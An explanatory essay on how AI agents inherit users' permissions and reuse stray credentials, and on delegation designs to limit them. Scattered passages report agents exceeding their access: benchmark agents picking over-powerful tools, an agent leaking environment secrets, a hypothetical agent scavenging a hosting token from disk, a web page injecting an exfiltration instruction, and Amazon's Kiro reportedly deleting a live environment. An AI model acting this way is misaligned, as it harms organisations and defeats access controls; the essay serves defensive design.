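# How AI agents inherit permissions and reuse credentials, and why periodic access reviews cannot keep up

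## What an agent's access consists of

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools that read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. On any system that protects its data, these actions require access, and often nobody creates that access for the agent. The agent instead runs under the login of the person who started it, with keys already on the machine, or through a service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) that a team set up for another purpose. Organisations typically review who has which access every few months, but an agent can use all of its access in an afternoon. Much of the trouble with agents and permissions arises because agents use access faster than organisations review it. Some of the access, however, was too broad from the start, and no review schedule would have prevented that.

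### How a system decides whether to honour a request

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around every object worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard has to know who may come in, and each visitor needs a reliable way to show who they are, and either of these can fail without the other.

Authentication determines who is making a request. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) defines it as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to an account. The system infers who the person is from that proof. Authorization determines what the account may do. It is made up of permissions, each of which allows one kind of action on one resource, so reading a log and deleting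 it take two permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check authority on every access to every object, and they distrusted shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.

Engineers use the word "credential" loosely for anything a system accepts as proof of identity or authority: a password, a key, a token, the session cookie that keeps a browser logged in. (NIST's definition is narrower: the record that ties an identity to an authenticator.)

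Assigning permissions one at a time to a thousand employees is impractical, so administrators bundle them into roles. In an airline example from the 1975 paper, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings, while a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list. A role covers everything a job might require over months, so most of its permissions go unused on any given afternoon. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, calls this a compromise that made sense for people, because nobody could work out their access task by task. In his test on synthetic tasks at a fictional company, limiting each department to its role removed only 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions that granting everything would have left open. Adding a classifier that read each task description and predicted the permissions it needed raised that to 84.4%.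 The second figure slightly overstates the benefit, because it also counts permissions that the classifier wrongly withheld, and about a fifth of the tasks lost something they needed.

A password is worse than a role because it opens everything its owner can open. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which specifies a standard by which web services let one program act for a user, lists the problems that arose when people gave their passwords to other companies' applications. The application stored the password and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it.

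OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a limited grant. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's photos:

1. The printing service asks for access to the photos.
2. The owner logs in at an authorization server, which the photo site trusts, and approves the request. The printing service never sees her password.
3. The authorization server issues a token with a scope (the actions and resources for which it is valid) and a lifetime.
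4. The printing service presents the token with each request, and the photo site checks it before it hands anything over.

In that last step, the photo site checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines an error for each case, "invalid_token" for an expired or revoked token and "insufficient_scope" for a genuine token whose scope is too narrow. The paper's sample token expires after 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token, a second credential that the program can use to fetch new access tokens, so access can last longer than an hour.

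### Least privilege, standing access and reviews

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Security people call this the principle of least privilege. The first reason they gave was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. For example, a program without permission to delete an archive can't delete it by mistake. The principle also shortens investigations, because there are fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

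Almost everyone agrees with the principle of least privilege, but few organisations achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measurements. Microsoft reported in 2023 that identities in cloud systems used 1% of the permissions they held, and Koishybayev and colleagues found in 2022 that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) had more privilege than they needed. The Microsoft figure warrants some caution because it comes from a post announcing the company's identity products. The paper says excess authority persists because its holders mostly never use it, which is believable, since unused access causes them no trouble and nobody complains about it.

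Most of that excess is standing access, which stays valid until someone removes it. Organisations usually remove it through access reviews, periodic checks in which a responsible person, often a manager, confirms or removes each account's permissions. The identities and roles that today's agents rely on change slowly, and organisations review them "periodically, if at all", in the words of the same paper.

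### Why an agent differs from a script with the same credential

Suppose a nightly script and an agent hold the same token. The script may have bugs, and bad input may trigger an unusual branch, but anyone who reads code can list the tables it opens and the files it writes before the token is issued. The agent is given a goal and chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so there is no such list to check when someone grants it access.

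*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which gives another party the data. Permission for one need not cover the other, and the user who asked for the report probably never thought about the choice. Requests to agents are also vaguer than a click on a button, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes as a clear, recordable sign of what the user wants. A user may give an agent a long email thread with an instruction on top, and the agent has to work out how much authority the request gives it.

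An agent's effective permissions are everything it can bring about through any credential or tool within its reach, whether or not anyone intended it. They are the only list of its possible actions available in advance. When a script has permissions it doesn't need, they matter mainly if an attacker or a bug exploits them, but an agent can choose to use them itself.

Agents do take those options. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a weaker tool is enough but a more powerful one is also available. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 agents it covered chose more power than they needed in over 30% of cases. A follow-up on eight models, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labelled each tool with its privilege level. This cut the rate of excess choices by up to 19.3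 percentage points, but on most models the label alone mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege helped further, but even the best combination completed only 51.1% of the scenarios without a risky tool. These are simulations with a handful of interchangeable tools, so the rates won't carry over to a real company. But they make it hard to argue that surplus permissions are harmless because the agent doesn't need them.

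Least privilege therefore matters more for agents and is also harder to get right. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to agents' flexibility, which makes them valuable but also tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the goal of limiting an agent to the minimum access its current task needs, adjusting that access as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorization for anything more. How to achieve this is an open question. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST released for public comment, asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

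### Inherited trust

The system receiving a request usually cannot distinguish an agent from the person whose credentials it uses. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that anyone holding them can use in the same way, with no further proof. The server checks that the token is valid, looks up what its owner may do, and responds. An engineer, an agent on her laptop and a thief who has her token can therefore all send the same request.

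An agent inherits the trust that the organisation placed in its user. Someone interviewed her, trained her and decided that she could restart servers, but no one made that decision about the agent, which has the access only because she does. South writes that agents "often act indistinguishably from users" and lists the resulting gap in accountability among the problems still to solve. Inherited trust also makes possible the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The 1975 paper noted that checking every access requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. A bearer token identifies only a grant, not the source of the request.

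Inherited access is working as intended. It lets an engineer install an agent and have it doing useful work ten minutes later without filing an IT ticket, and any replacement has to compete with that convenience.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a failing staging deployment (the test copy of a service, used to try out a release before customers see it). The repair needs 6 permissions, but the agent runs under her login and so has all 120 of hers. Her laptop also holds a token for the company's hosting provider. The token was meant for managing domain names, but it is valid for the whole hosting account and never expires. The agent makes 20 calls a minute, and the company reviews access every 90 days.

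When the agent restarts the staging service, the server checks the engineer's session, finds the permission in her role and allows the restart. It would also allow a call that used any of the role's other 114 permissions. Suppose the repair then stalls, and the agent, searching the disk for another way to proceed, finds the hosting token. The provider will accept the token for anything in the account, because only the person who created it knows that it was meant just for domain names. This is credential reuse, in which a credential serves a task or an actor other than the one it was issued for. Saltzer and Schroeder compared such uniform protection to keeping diamonds in one vault, where a person with the combination can take any of them.

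The agent makes 1,200 calls in an hour of this work. If the last access review was yesterday, the next is 89 days away, and the reviewer will then see an engineer with an engineer's role and find nothing wrong. The hosting token may not be on the reviewer's list.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores code, through an older type of personal token with broad scope. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. Granting a narrower token at the start would fit that task but wouldn't solve the problem, because the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that might concern another repository.

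### The order of the work

Anyone who has to grant this agent access, or judge whether a colleague granted it safely, should first find out what it can reach, because the engineer's role covers 120 permissions but not the hosting token. The next decision is whether the agent uses the engineer's permissions or its own, which determines whether any system can tell the agent from the engineer. That decision also determines how she can give the agent only part of her authority, and how the agent can give even less to any sub-agent it starts.

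Limiting an agent to 6 permissions achieves little if it can also read the hosting token on the same disk, so the next step is to shut off credentials that nobody gave it. After that comes deciding how soon the remaining access must end, given that the agent can make 20 calls a minute. The periodic review should be redesigned only after that decision, because until then it's hard to know what a review can still usefully catch. Some actions will remain dangerous even under a narrow, short-lived grant, and those should wait for a person's approval. Setting up approvals before the other limits would overwhelm that person with unnecessary requests. Testing comes last because it requires the limits to be in place, but the logs that make each action traceable should run from the first day.

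## Finding what an agent can reach through its host and its user

The company's identity system lists the engineer's role, but not the hosting token or any other access her agent gets from its host machine and her connected accounts. Finding that access requires checking each channel through which the agent gets it.

### Ambient authority

To read a file on a Unix machine, a program calls open() with the file's name. It supplies no password or reason. The operating system allows or refuses the call based on the account the program runs under. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up to it.

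Most software depends on this arrangement, so permissions belong to the account rather than the program. Miller and colleagues knew of no system that used access control lists (each resource's list of the accounts that may use it) and treated each running program as a separate user. Phones now come closer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how a phone app declares the permissions it wants and the user has to grant them. On an ordinary laptop, though, the engineer's text editor and her agent mostly count as the same user.

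The classic confused deputy is a compiler with write access to a billing file called BILL. A user names BILL as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The compiler has permission to write there for a different purpose, and it has no way to specify that the operating system should use only the user's permissions for this request. An agent is in the same position whenever a file name or an instruction comes from a web page it has read.

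A token in a file isn't ambient in this sense, because a program has to read it and present it. But many command-line tools look for their credentials in a standard place and attach them to every request, so an agent that runs one can use the credentials without handling them itself.

### What the host passes on

An agent started from a terminal is a new process that normally runs under the same user account as the program that started it. It also gets a copy of that program's environment variables, which are named text values that programs read for their settings. Developers often put database passwords and keys in these variables to keep them out of the code. If the engineer set a production password in that terminal this morning for another job, the agent she starts there in the afternoon has it too, and so does every command the agent runs.

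*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested this with a GPT-5.1 agent that had five tools, including a shell for running commands. In the scenario with secrets in the environment variables, the agent went beyond its task in all ten runs without safeguards. We can't estimate how often this happens at work from ten runs of one model in a scenario built to expose the problem. But the leak required no software flaw, because any command the agent runs gets the variables, even if a file in a stranger's repository prompted the command.

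Files on the disk usually hold more credentials than the environment does. A developer's home directory may contain the cloud provider's login settings, keys for servers, and passwords that someone wrote down when the databases they open were still test databases. File permissions keep other users of the machine from reading these files, but the agent runs as the developer and can read them. The hosting token in the running example is in one of these files.

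On a rented cloud machine, the credential may come from a role instead of a file. An administrator attaches the role to the machine, and the provider supplies temporary credentials for it to the software running there. This is good practice for ordinary services because there is no long-lived key to steal. However, an agent installed on the machine later can generally use the role too. Some of these roles are very broad. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that over 70% of the Amazon cloud accounts it assessed had at least one virtual machine with access to every storage bucket.

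Goel also counts network access as something an agent inherits. Some internal services accept any request from inside the company network without a login, so an agent on that network can use them. This access is easy to overlook because a search for keys and tokens won't find it.

### What the user and the builder pass on

A browser sends its session cookies with each request, so an agent operating the browser is logged in wherever its user is. OpenAI gave the agent in its Atlas browser a logged-out mode that ignored existing cookies. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates.

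Agents that browse from a remote machine build up their own login sessions. In August 2026, a MacStories reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and stayed signed in to them in ChatGPT's cloud browser, so the agent could also use both sites from a Mac (*Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*). Checking only the Mac's own browser would have missed those sessions. OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT agent to log out when they finish and to clear remote browser data after sensitive sessions, which is sensible but relies on people remembering to do it.

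When a user approves a connector (a ready-made link between the agent and another service, such as a mail account) through OAuth for one task, a refresh token may keep it working for months of unrelated tasks. Connectors can also create risks in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. For instance, reading a confidential file and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that can do both can leak the file.

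An agent can also get access from its builder. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, employees build agents for their colleagues, and Microsoft warns that a builder can add a tool using personal credentials. The agent then uses those credentials for everyone who talks to it, so a colleague who can't open a sales database may still be able to ask the agent what is in it. Microsoft recommends this setting only for low-risk uses, such as finding a support phone number, or where access is implicit. Microsoft's control for blocking builders' credentials was due on 25 August 2026, according to a notice that itelio reposted, and is off by default. The builder's access belongs on the list of what a shared agent can reach, whatever the organisation decides about whose permissions the agent should use.

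### Computing effective permissions

One credential often leads to another. A login opens a file, the file contains a token, and the token opens a service that stores more passwords. A single pass over the laptop will miss some of these, so the search has to continue until it stops finding anything:

1. List every credential the agent can reach at the start, through all the channels above. Include its network position, although that isn't strictly a credential.
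2. For each credential, list the permissions it opens. Get these from the service that accepts it, because the credential's name may only reflect what someone wanted it for.
3. For each permission, look for further credentials that it would let the agent read, create or borrow.
4. Return to step 2 with the new credentials, and stop when a round adds none.

In symbols, let $C_0$ be the credentials from step 1, $P(c)$ the permissions that credential $c$ opens, and $D(p)$ the credentials that permission $p$ leads to. Each round computes

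$$C_{n+1} = C_n \cup \bigcup_{c \in C_n} \bigcup_{p \in P(c)} D(p).$$

The search ends when $C_{n+1} = C_n$, and the effective permissions are then the union of $P(c)$ over all the credentials in the set. It always ends if it only adds existing credentials, because the set never shrinks and a company has finitely many of them. If a credential has permission to create new keys, the search could go on forever. The simplest fix is to count that permission once, as access to everything a new key could give access to.

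Borrowed credentials are the easiest to overlook. Goel describes an agent that runs in a sealed-off container but can start a build pipeline, an automated job that tests and releases code. The pipeline has production credentials and runs a script that the agent can write. The agent never sees those credentials, but it can do what they allow, so they go on the list. The same applies if the agent can take on another role or edit its own.

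In the running example, suppose the hosting token grants 40 permissions, none of them in the engineer's role, and only 4 concern domain names. Suppose also that one of the hosted services has a production database password in its settings.

| Round | New credential | How the agent reaches it | Permissions added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer's login | The agent runs under it | 120 | 120 |
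| 2 | Hosting token | Her login can read the file | 40 | 160 |
| 3 | Production database password | The token can read the service's settings | 10 | 170 |
| 4 | None | | 0 | 170 |

The repair needs 6 permissions and the agent has 170. The engineer's manager would probably have said 120, and the person who created the token, thinking only of domain names, would have said 124. The total is a crude measure, because deleting a production database counts the same as viewing a domain record. Reading through the list for the most harmful permissions is more useful than getting the exact number right.

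Step 2 causes the most trouble. Some services report a token's scope on request. When a service doesn't, it is safest to assume the token opens the whole account. The search should run under the agent's own account and in the environment where the agent normally starts, because an administrator's console won't show what is on the disk. It's better to use a script than to ask the agent, because passwords could end up in the agent's transcript.

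An agent's own settings screen doesn't show everything the agent can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes an agent program called IronClaw that controls its isolated tools through four permissions, such as reading files in the workspace. That permission is too coarse to show that one of the files contains a hosting token.

### Why unused permissions matter more with an agent

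Most people use only a small part of their access, and the rest has been fairly harmless. For example, somebody might share a folder of salary files with the whole company by mistake. An employee has permission to open it, but she doesn't know it exists and won't try every folder to find out. Then she gets a document assistant that searches everything she can open. When she asks what the company pays its contractors, the assistant answers from the salary folder. Her question was reasonable and the assistant stayed within her permissions, but it exposed files that had been safe only because nobody came across them.

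Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint project with Cyera, found that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their 3.6 billion permissions in business applications unused over 90 days. This is vendor data, as Oso sells authorization software and Cyera sells data security. Oso acknowledges that the sample consists of companies that already invest in managing access, so workers at other companies may well leave an even larger share unused.

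The 96% figure also combines active and inactive accounts. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the period, while the others had working credentials but never opened the system. Active workers left 83% of their permissions unused. (If 4% of workers use 17% of their permissions, overall use is less than 1%, so these figures must be different kinds of averages.) For an agent confined to an application that its user works in every day, 83% is the better estimate of unused permissions. The inactive accounts matter when an agent can open any application under the user's login, including ones the user has never opened.

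Oso's way of counting permissions misses some unused access. It treats each action on a type of resource as one permission, so someone who may read 500 sales records and reads only one has used that permission in full. A separate measure, which counts records, found that workers opened only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. That figure is more relevant to a document assistant.

Oso contrasts that 9% with an agent reaching 100% in seconds, but labels the comparison an illustration, not a finding. At the running example's 20 calls a minute, an agent that opened 50,000 customer records one by one would need about 42 hours, which still fits into a weekend. A single bulk export could be much faster.

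Microsoft's figure of 1% for cloud systems comes from more than 500 risk assessments, in which over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions for 90 days. Neither this figure nor Oso's shows how much access people could do without. An engineer might go a year without restoring a backup and then need that permission urgently.

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) directly measured how many permissions applications need. They took 789 open-source applications made of small functions that run on Amazon's cloud, and wrote a program that reads the source code, finds each call to a cloud service and works out which permission it requires. The applications had 418.75 permissions on average and needed 1.55. Just over half had no excess permissions, so the average doesn't describe the typical application well. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant many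 permissions in one line. For example, a single wildcard for Amazon's storage service grants all 106 of its actions.

Applications in which all functions shared one policy also had a higher overprivilege ratio (95.94) than those in which each function had its own (3.60). In 18.8% of applications, unneeded permissions could be used to gain further privileges, which would mean another round of searching in the procedure above. Public code on GitHub may be sloppier than the code companies run privately, so the exact figures may not carry over. The method can't determine which permissions an agent needs, because no code lists the agent's calls in advance, but it can check the services whose roles an agent might inherit.

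### Agents that nobody has listed

The procedure assumes that someone knows the agent exists. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, reported from a survey commissioned by Token Security that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents in their systems. Respondents can report an unknown agent only after finding or suspecting one, so the figure may mostly reflect how many organisations have done so.

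An employee can build an agent in Copilot Studio, or switch on an agent feature in software the company already pays for, without needing a server or a new account. Nothing then prompts the IT department to add the agent to its list, and the agent's requests may arrive under the employee's name. Finding such agents requires checking each product's administration pages and the OAuth grants that users have approved. Some of this work can be automated. For example, Maester's *MT.1118*, one of a set of configuration tests for Microsoft's cloud, flags Copilot Studio agents whose tools run on their author's credentials.

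Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, asked how organisations identify the agents they do know about. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents could choose several answers:

- 52% used an application or workload identity (an account for a piece of software).
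- 43% used a shared service account.
- 36% gave the agent an identity of its own.
- 31% let it act under a human user's identity.

Only 18% said that an agent's access was typically based on its own permissions. Just over half said that agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for a person or another system, and another 19% didn't know.

In this survey, 32% of respondents said they could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The survey's summary describes the other 68% as organisations unable to clearly distinguish the two, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) repeats the claim. But that 68% presumably includes respondents who could tell them apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it.

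Ownership is unclear too. Baron found that 28% of respondents named security as the team mainly responsible for agents' access, 21% named development and 19% named IT, while 9% said there was no clear owner. Naming a team isn't enough when an agent misbehaves and someone has to decide whether to switch it off. Microsoft recommends a named owner and a documented purpose for each agent. An inventory entry should also record where the agent runs, whose credentials it uses, and when someone last computed its effective permissions, because one new login or connector can change them.

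Owners also change jobs. If an agent runs under its builder's login, closing the account when she leaves will usually stop the agent, and the team that relies on it may ask IT to keep the account open. If the agent uses a service account or a separate token, it may keep running after her account is closed, with nobody left who knows what it is for. Few organisations seem ready for either case. In the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. In a separate survey for Oasis Security, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Both sponsors sell products for this problem, so the exact percentages deserve some doubt. A basic safeguard takes little effort in any case. Whenever someone leaves, IT can look up their agents in the inventory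 and either find each one a new owner or shut it down.

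## Choosing whose permissions the agent acts with

The agent in the running example can use 170 permissions, and 120 of them come from the engineer's login, which it uses only because that is the default. An organisation can choose one of three other arrangements, each of which gives the agent a different set of permissions for the same repair.

### Four arrangements and what each allows

Let $U$ be the permissions the user has and $T$ the permissions the task needs. Let $A$ be the agent's ceiling, the most an administrator will let this agent do for anyone.

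An agent that uses the engineer's session can do everything in $U$. The systems it contacts identify it only as her, so the agent is impersonating her, even though she started it herself and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

With delegation, the agent acts for the engineer, and the receiving system can identify both of them. The system can then require that she has the permission, that the agent's ceiling includes it and that the task calls for it. If the agent's token carries enough information for these checks, the agent can do only what all three allow, $U \cap A \cap T$.

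An agent with its own identity has an account in its own name and can do everything in $A$. The logs show which agent acted, but not who asked it to, unless someone has arranged to record that.

A shared service account gives the agent the account's permissions, $S$, no matter who makes the request. Several programs may log in under the same name, so the logs often don't record which person or agent was involved. Shared accounts are popular despite this, as Baron's survey showed.

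Suppose the engineer's company limits coding agents to a list of 30 permissions. The list includes all 6 that the repair needs, and 25 of the 30 are also in the engineer's role. The other 5 let an agent read build records that engineers don't normally see. Suppose also that the company's release pipeline has a service account with 80 permissions, including the 6 for the repair, and that she has 50 of those 80.

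| Arrangement | Formula | Permissions | Surplus to the repair | Beyond the engineer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's session | $U$ | 120 | 114 | 0 |
| Delegation | $U \cap A \cap T$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's own identity | $A$ | 30 | 24 | 5 |
| Shared service account | $S$ | 80 | 74 | 30 |

The shared account lets the engineer do things through the agent that the company has decided she shouldn't do, because 30 of its permissions go beyond her role. Her own session has more permissions in total, but using it can't give her access she doesn't already have.

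Delegation performs much better, mostly because of $T$, but $T$ is hard to specify. Nobody can list an agent's steps in advance, so someone has to guess which permissions the task needs. A company that doesn't want to guess can use $U \cap A$, which leaves 25 permissions here. That is more than the repair needs but far fewer than 120, and it requires only two lists that someone can write beforehand.

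All these figures assume that the agent has no other credentials. If it still runs under the engineer's account on her laptop, it can pick up her login and the hosting token there, which brings the figure back to about 170 regardless of what its delegated token allows.

*Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei, describes a scheme closely similar to the delegation formula. An agent may open a resource only if a user who may open it has delegated authority to the agent, the delegation covers that resource, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation where the resource belongs. In the paper's example, Bob may view a folder of design documents that belongs to the engineering department. He delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the same department. The agent can view the folder until the hour is up or someone removes its session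 from the department. Neither way of ending access requires editing the folder's own access list, which is convenient in a company with thousands of folders.

### A ceiling that is one permission too low

Suppose the people who wrote the ceiling thought restarting a service was too risky for an agent and left it out. The ceiling now has 29 permissions, 5 of which are both in the engineer's role and needed for the task. The agent reads the logs, finds the fault, corrects the configuration and builds a new version, but the server rejects its request to restart the staging service, so staging stays down. An agent with its own identity and the same ceiling fails at the same point, while an agent using the engineer's session or the shared account finishes the job.

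This does little harm if the agent stops and reports the refusal, because the engineer can restart the service herself in half a minute. The larger problem is that she has learned the agent gets stuck with restricted permissions but not under her own login, so she may well use her login next time. The company's records would then list the 5 permissions it carefully granted the agent, while the agent works with 120.

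A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Noyan's classifier withheld something that was needed in about a fifth of tasks. If the engineer switched to her full session every time that happened, and the other tasks ran with 6 permissions, the average would be

$$0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 120 = 28.8.$$

Suppose a looser limit of 10 permissions blocks only one task in fifty. The average is then $0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 120 = 12.2$, less than half the average under the tighter limit. The looser limit and its failure rate are invented, and an average doesn't show which permissions are dangerous. But a company that wants to reduce the access in use should measure how often people go around its limits as well as how tight those limits are.

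Some of these failures are avoidable. If the permissions a task needs are known in advance, a program can check that $T$ lies inside $U \cap A$ and request any that are missing before the agent changes anything. Otherwise, the refusal message should at least identify the missing permission and go to someone who can add it the same day.

### The confused deputy

An agent that can do more than its user brings back an old problem. The compiler described earlier, which overwrote a billing file, comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy's team gave the compiler a licence to write to files in its own directory, SYSX, so that it could store statistics there on which language features people used. The billing file was also in that directory, so the licence let the compiler overwrite it when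 a user named it as the file for debugging output.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse output files in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The output code was correct until someone added the licence, and to notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file. The same thing can happen to an agent when an administrator adds a tool to its account.

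Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". Its licence gives it authority to write the statistics, and the user gives it authority to write the debugging output. His team added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two, and other things besides files had access rules. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for her output file instead of the file's name. She has no capability for the billing file, so she can't direct the compiler to it.

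An agent with a shared account is in the compiler's position, and it can leak data even when nobody means to trick it. For example, a company might have an assistant in its internal chat that answers questions about customers. The assistant's service account can read the contract database because sales managers ask about contracts and discounts. A junior customer support employee can't open that database.

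1. She asks the assistant why one customer pays less than another.
2. The assistant queries the contract database through the service account.
3. The database finds that the service account may read contracts and returns both of them.
4. The assistant explains the discount to her, including its terms.

Her question was ordinary, and the database correctly applied its rule for the service account. But no system checked what she was allowed to read.

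Giving the assistant its own identity improves the log but does not stop the leak. Its ceiling $A$ still has to include the contracts, because the sales managers need them, and $A$ is the same for everyone who asks. The more people an agent serves, the wider its ceiling has to be, so the limit has to come from the user's own permissions, $U$. Under delegation, the database would also check the employee's permissions and refuse the request because she is not allowed to read contracts.

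It isn't always obvious whose permissions $U$ should stand for. If a sales manager asks the same question in a channel that the support employee also reads, the manager's permissions are too broad. The assistant has to use only the permissions shared by everyone who will see the answer, or reply to the manager in private.

Shared agents can also cause problems in a scheme like Ibrahim and Li's. Their rule for viewing a folder requires that a user with access has delegated to the agent, but not that this user made the current request. Suppose Bob has access and a colleague doesn't, and both delegate to the same agent. If the rule is read literally, the colleague's request could succeed because of Bob's delegation. Since the scheme links each session to a specific delegation, an implementation could prevent this by also checking the session's user. Alternatively, it could give each person a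 separate copy of the agent with its own identity.

Delegation doesn't help much when the instruction comes from a document. Suppose the engineer's agent reads a web page with an instruction to copy a configuration file to an outside address. The page's author has no permissions at the company, but the agent makes its requests on the engineer's behalf, so they pass every check on her permissions. Only a narrow $T$ can block them. A partial remedy, based on Hardy's capabilities, is to have the engineer pick the files for a task and let her choice grant access to only those files. This works well for editing a report, but less well for a repair where most of the work is finding the right file.

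### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times attributed the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon rejected this, and much of the disagreement concerns the permissions of one engineer's role.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four unnamed people told the newspaper. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild an environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Employees also described a recent incident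 involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon called the event user error and blamed a misconfigured role, saying that "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action" could have caused the same issue. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, no customer contacted the company about it, and core services such as storage and computing kept running. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted. It also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

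An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", which explains why the deletion was possible. With a correctly configured role, the server would presumably have refused the deletion, whether an agent or a person requested it. The misconfigured role doesn't explain the decision to delete the environment. An engineer could have made the same decision, but would not necessarily have been as likely to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this without published figures.

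The newspaper's account explains the agent's choice and why no colleague stopped it. Deleting and recreating is a routine way to repair a test environment, and an agent could easily do it in the wrong place. But the account rests on anonymous sources and doesn't establish that an engineer with the same role and no second approval would have done better.

Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action. It is unclear from either account whether someone had turned this setting off or had seen the request to delete an environment and approved it. Approval would make the case for user error much stronger, but if the setting was off, the role was probably the last thing that could have stopped the agent.

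The agent ran on the engineer's own session, so it had $U$, and $U$ was larger than anyone intended. The two accounts are compatible on this point. The misconfigured role was enough on its own to allow the interruption. Delegation with a task list that left out deletion would have prevented it even with the same role, because an unintended permission in $U$ does no harm unless $A$ and $T$ also include it.

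Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access (access to the systems that customers use). The Decoder's view that this is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error seems too harsh, since companies also add reviews after human mistakes. But peer review addresses the missing second approval more directly than it addresses a misconfigured role, so in practice Amazon seems to have accepted the newspaper's point. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for agents.

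### Inheriting the user's rules or trusting the agent less

Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should reuse the decisions companies have made over the years about which employees may open which documents. An agent can trigger too many different actions for anyone to list all the permitted ones, so limiting the resources it can reach is more realistic, and the existing rules already do that. An employee's agent would get the same rights to documents as the employee, without anyone writing a second policy.

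An assistant that depends on the employee's rights is also easier to maintain. When she moves to another team and loses access to a project, the assistant loses it at the same moment. If the agent has its own permission list, someone has to remember to update both her list and the agent's, and the two will stop matching.

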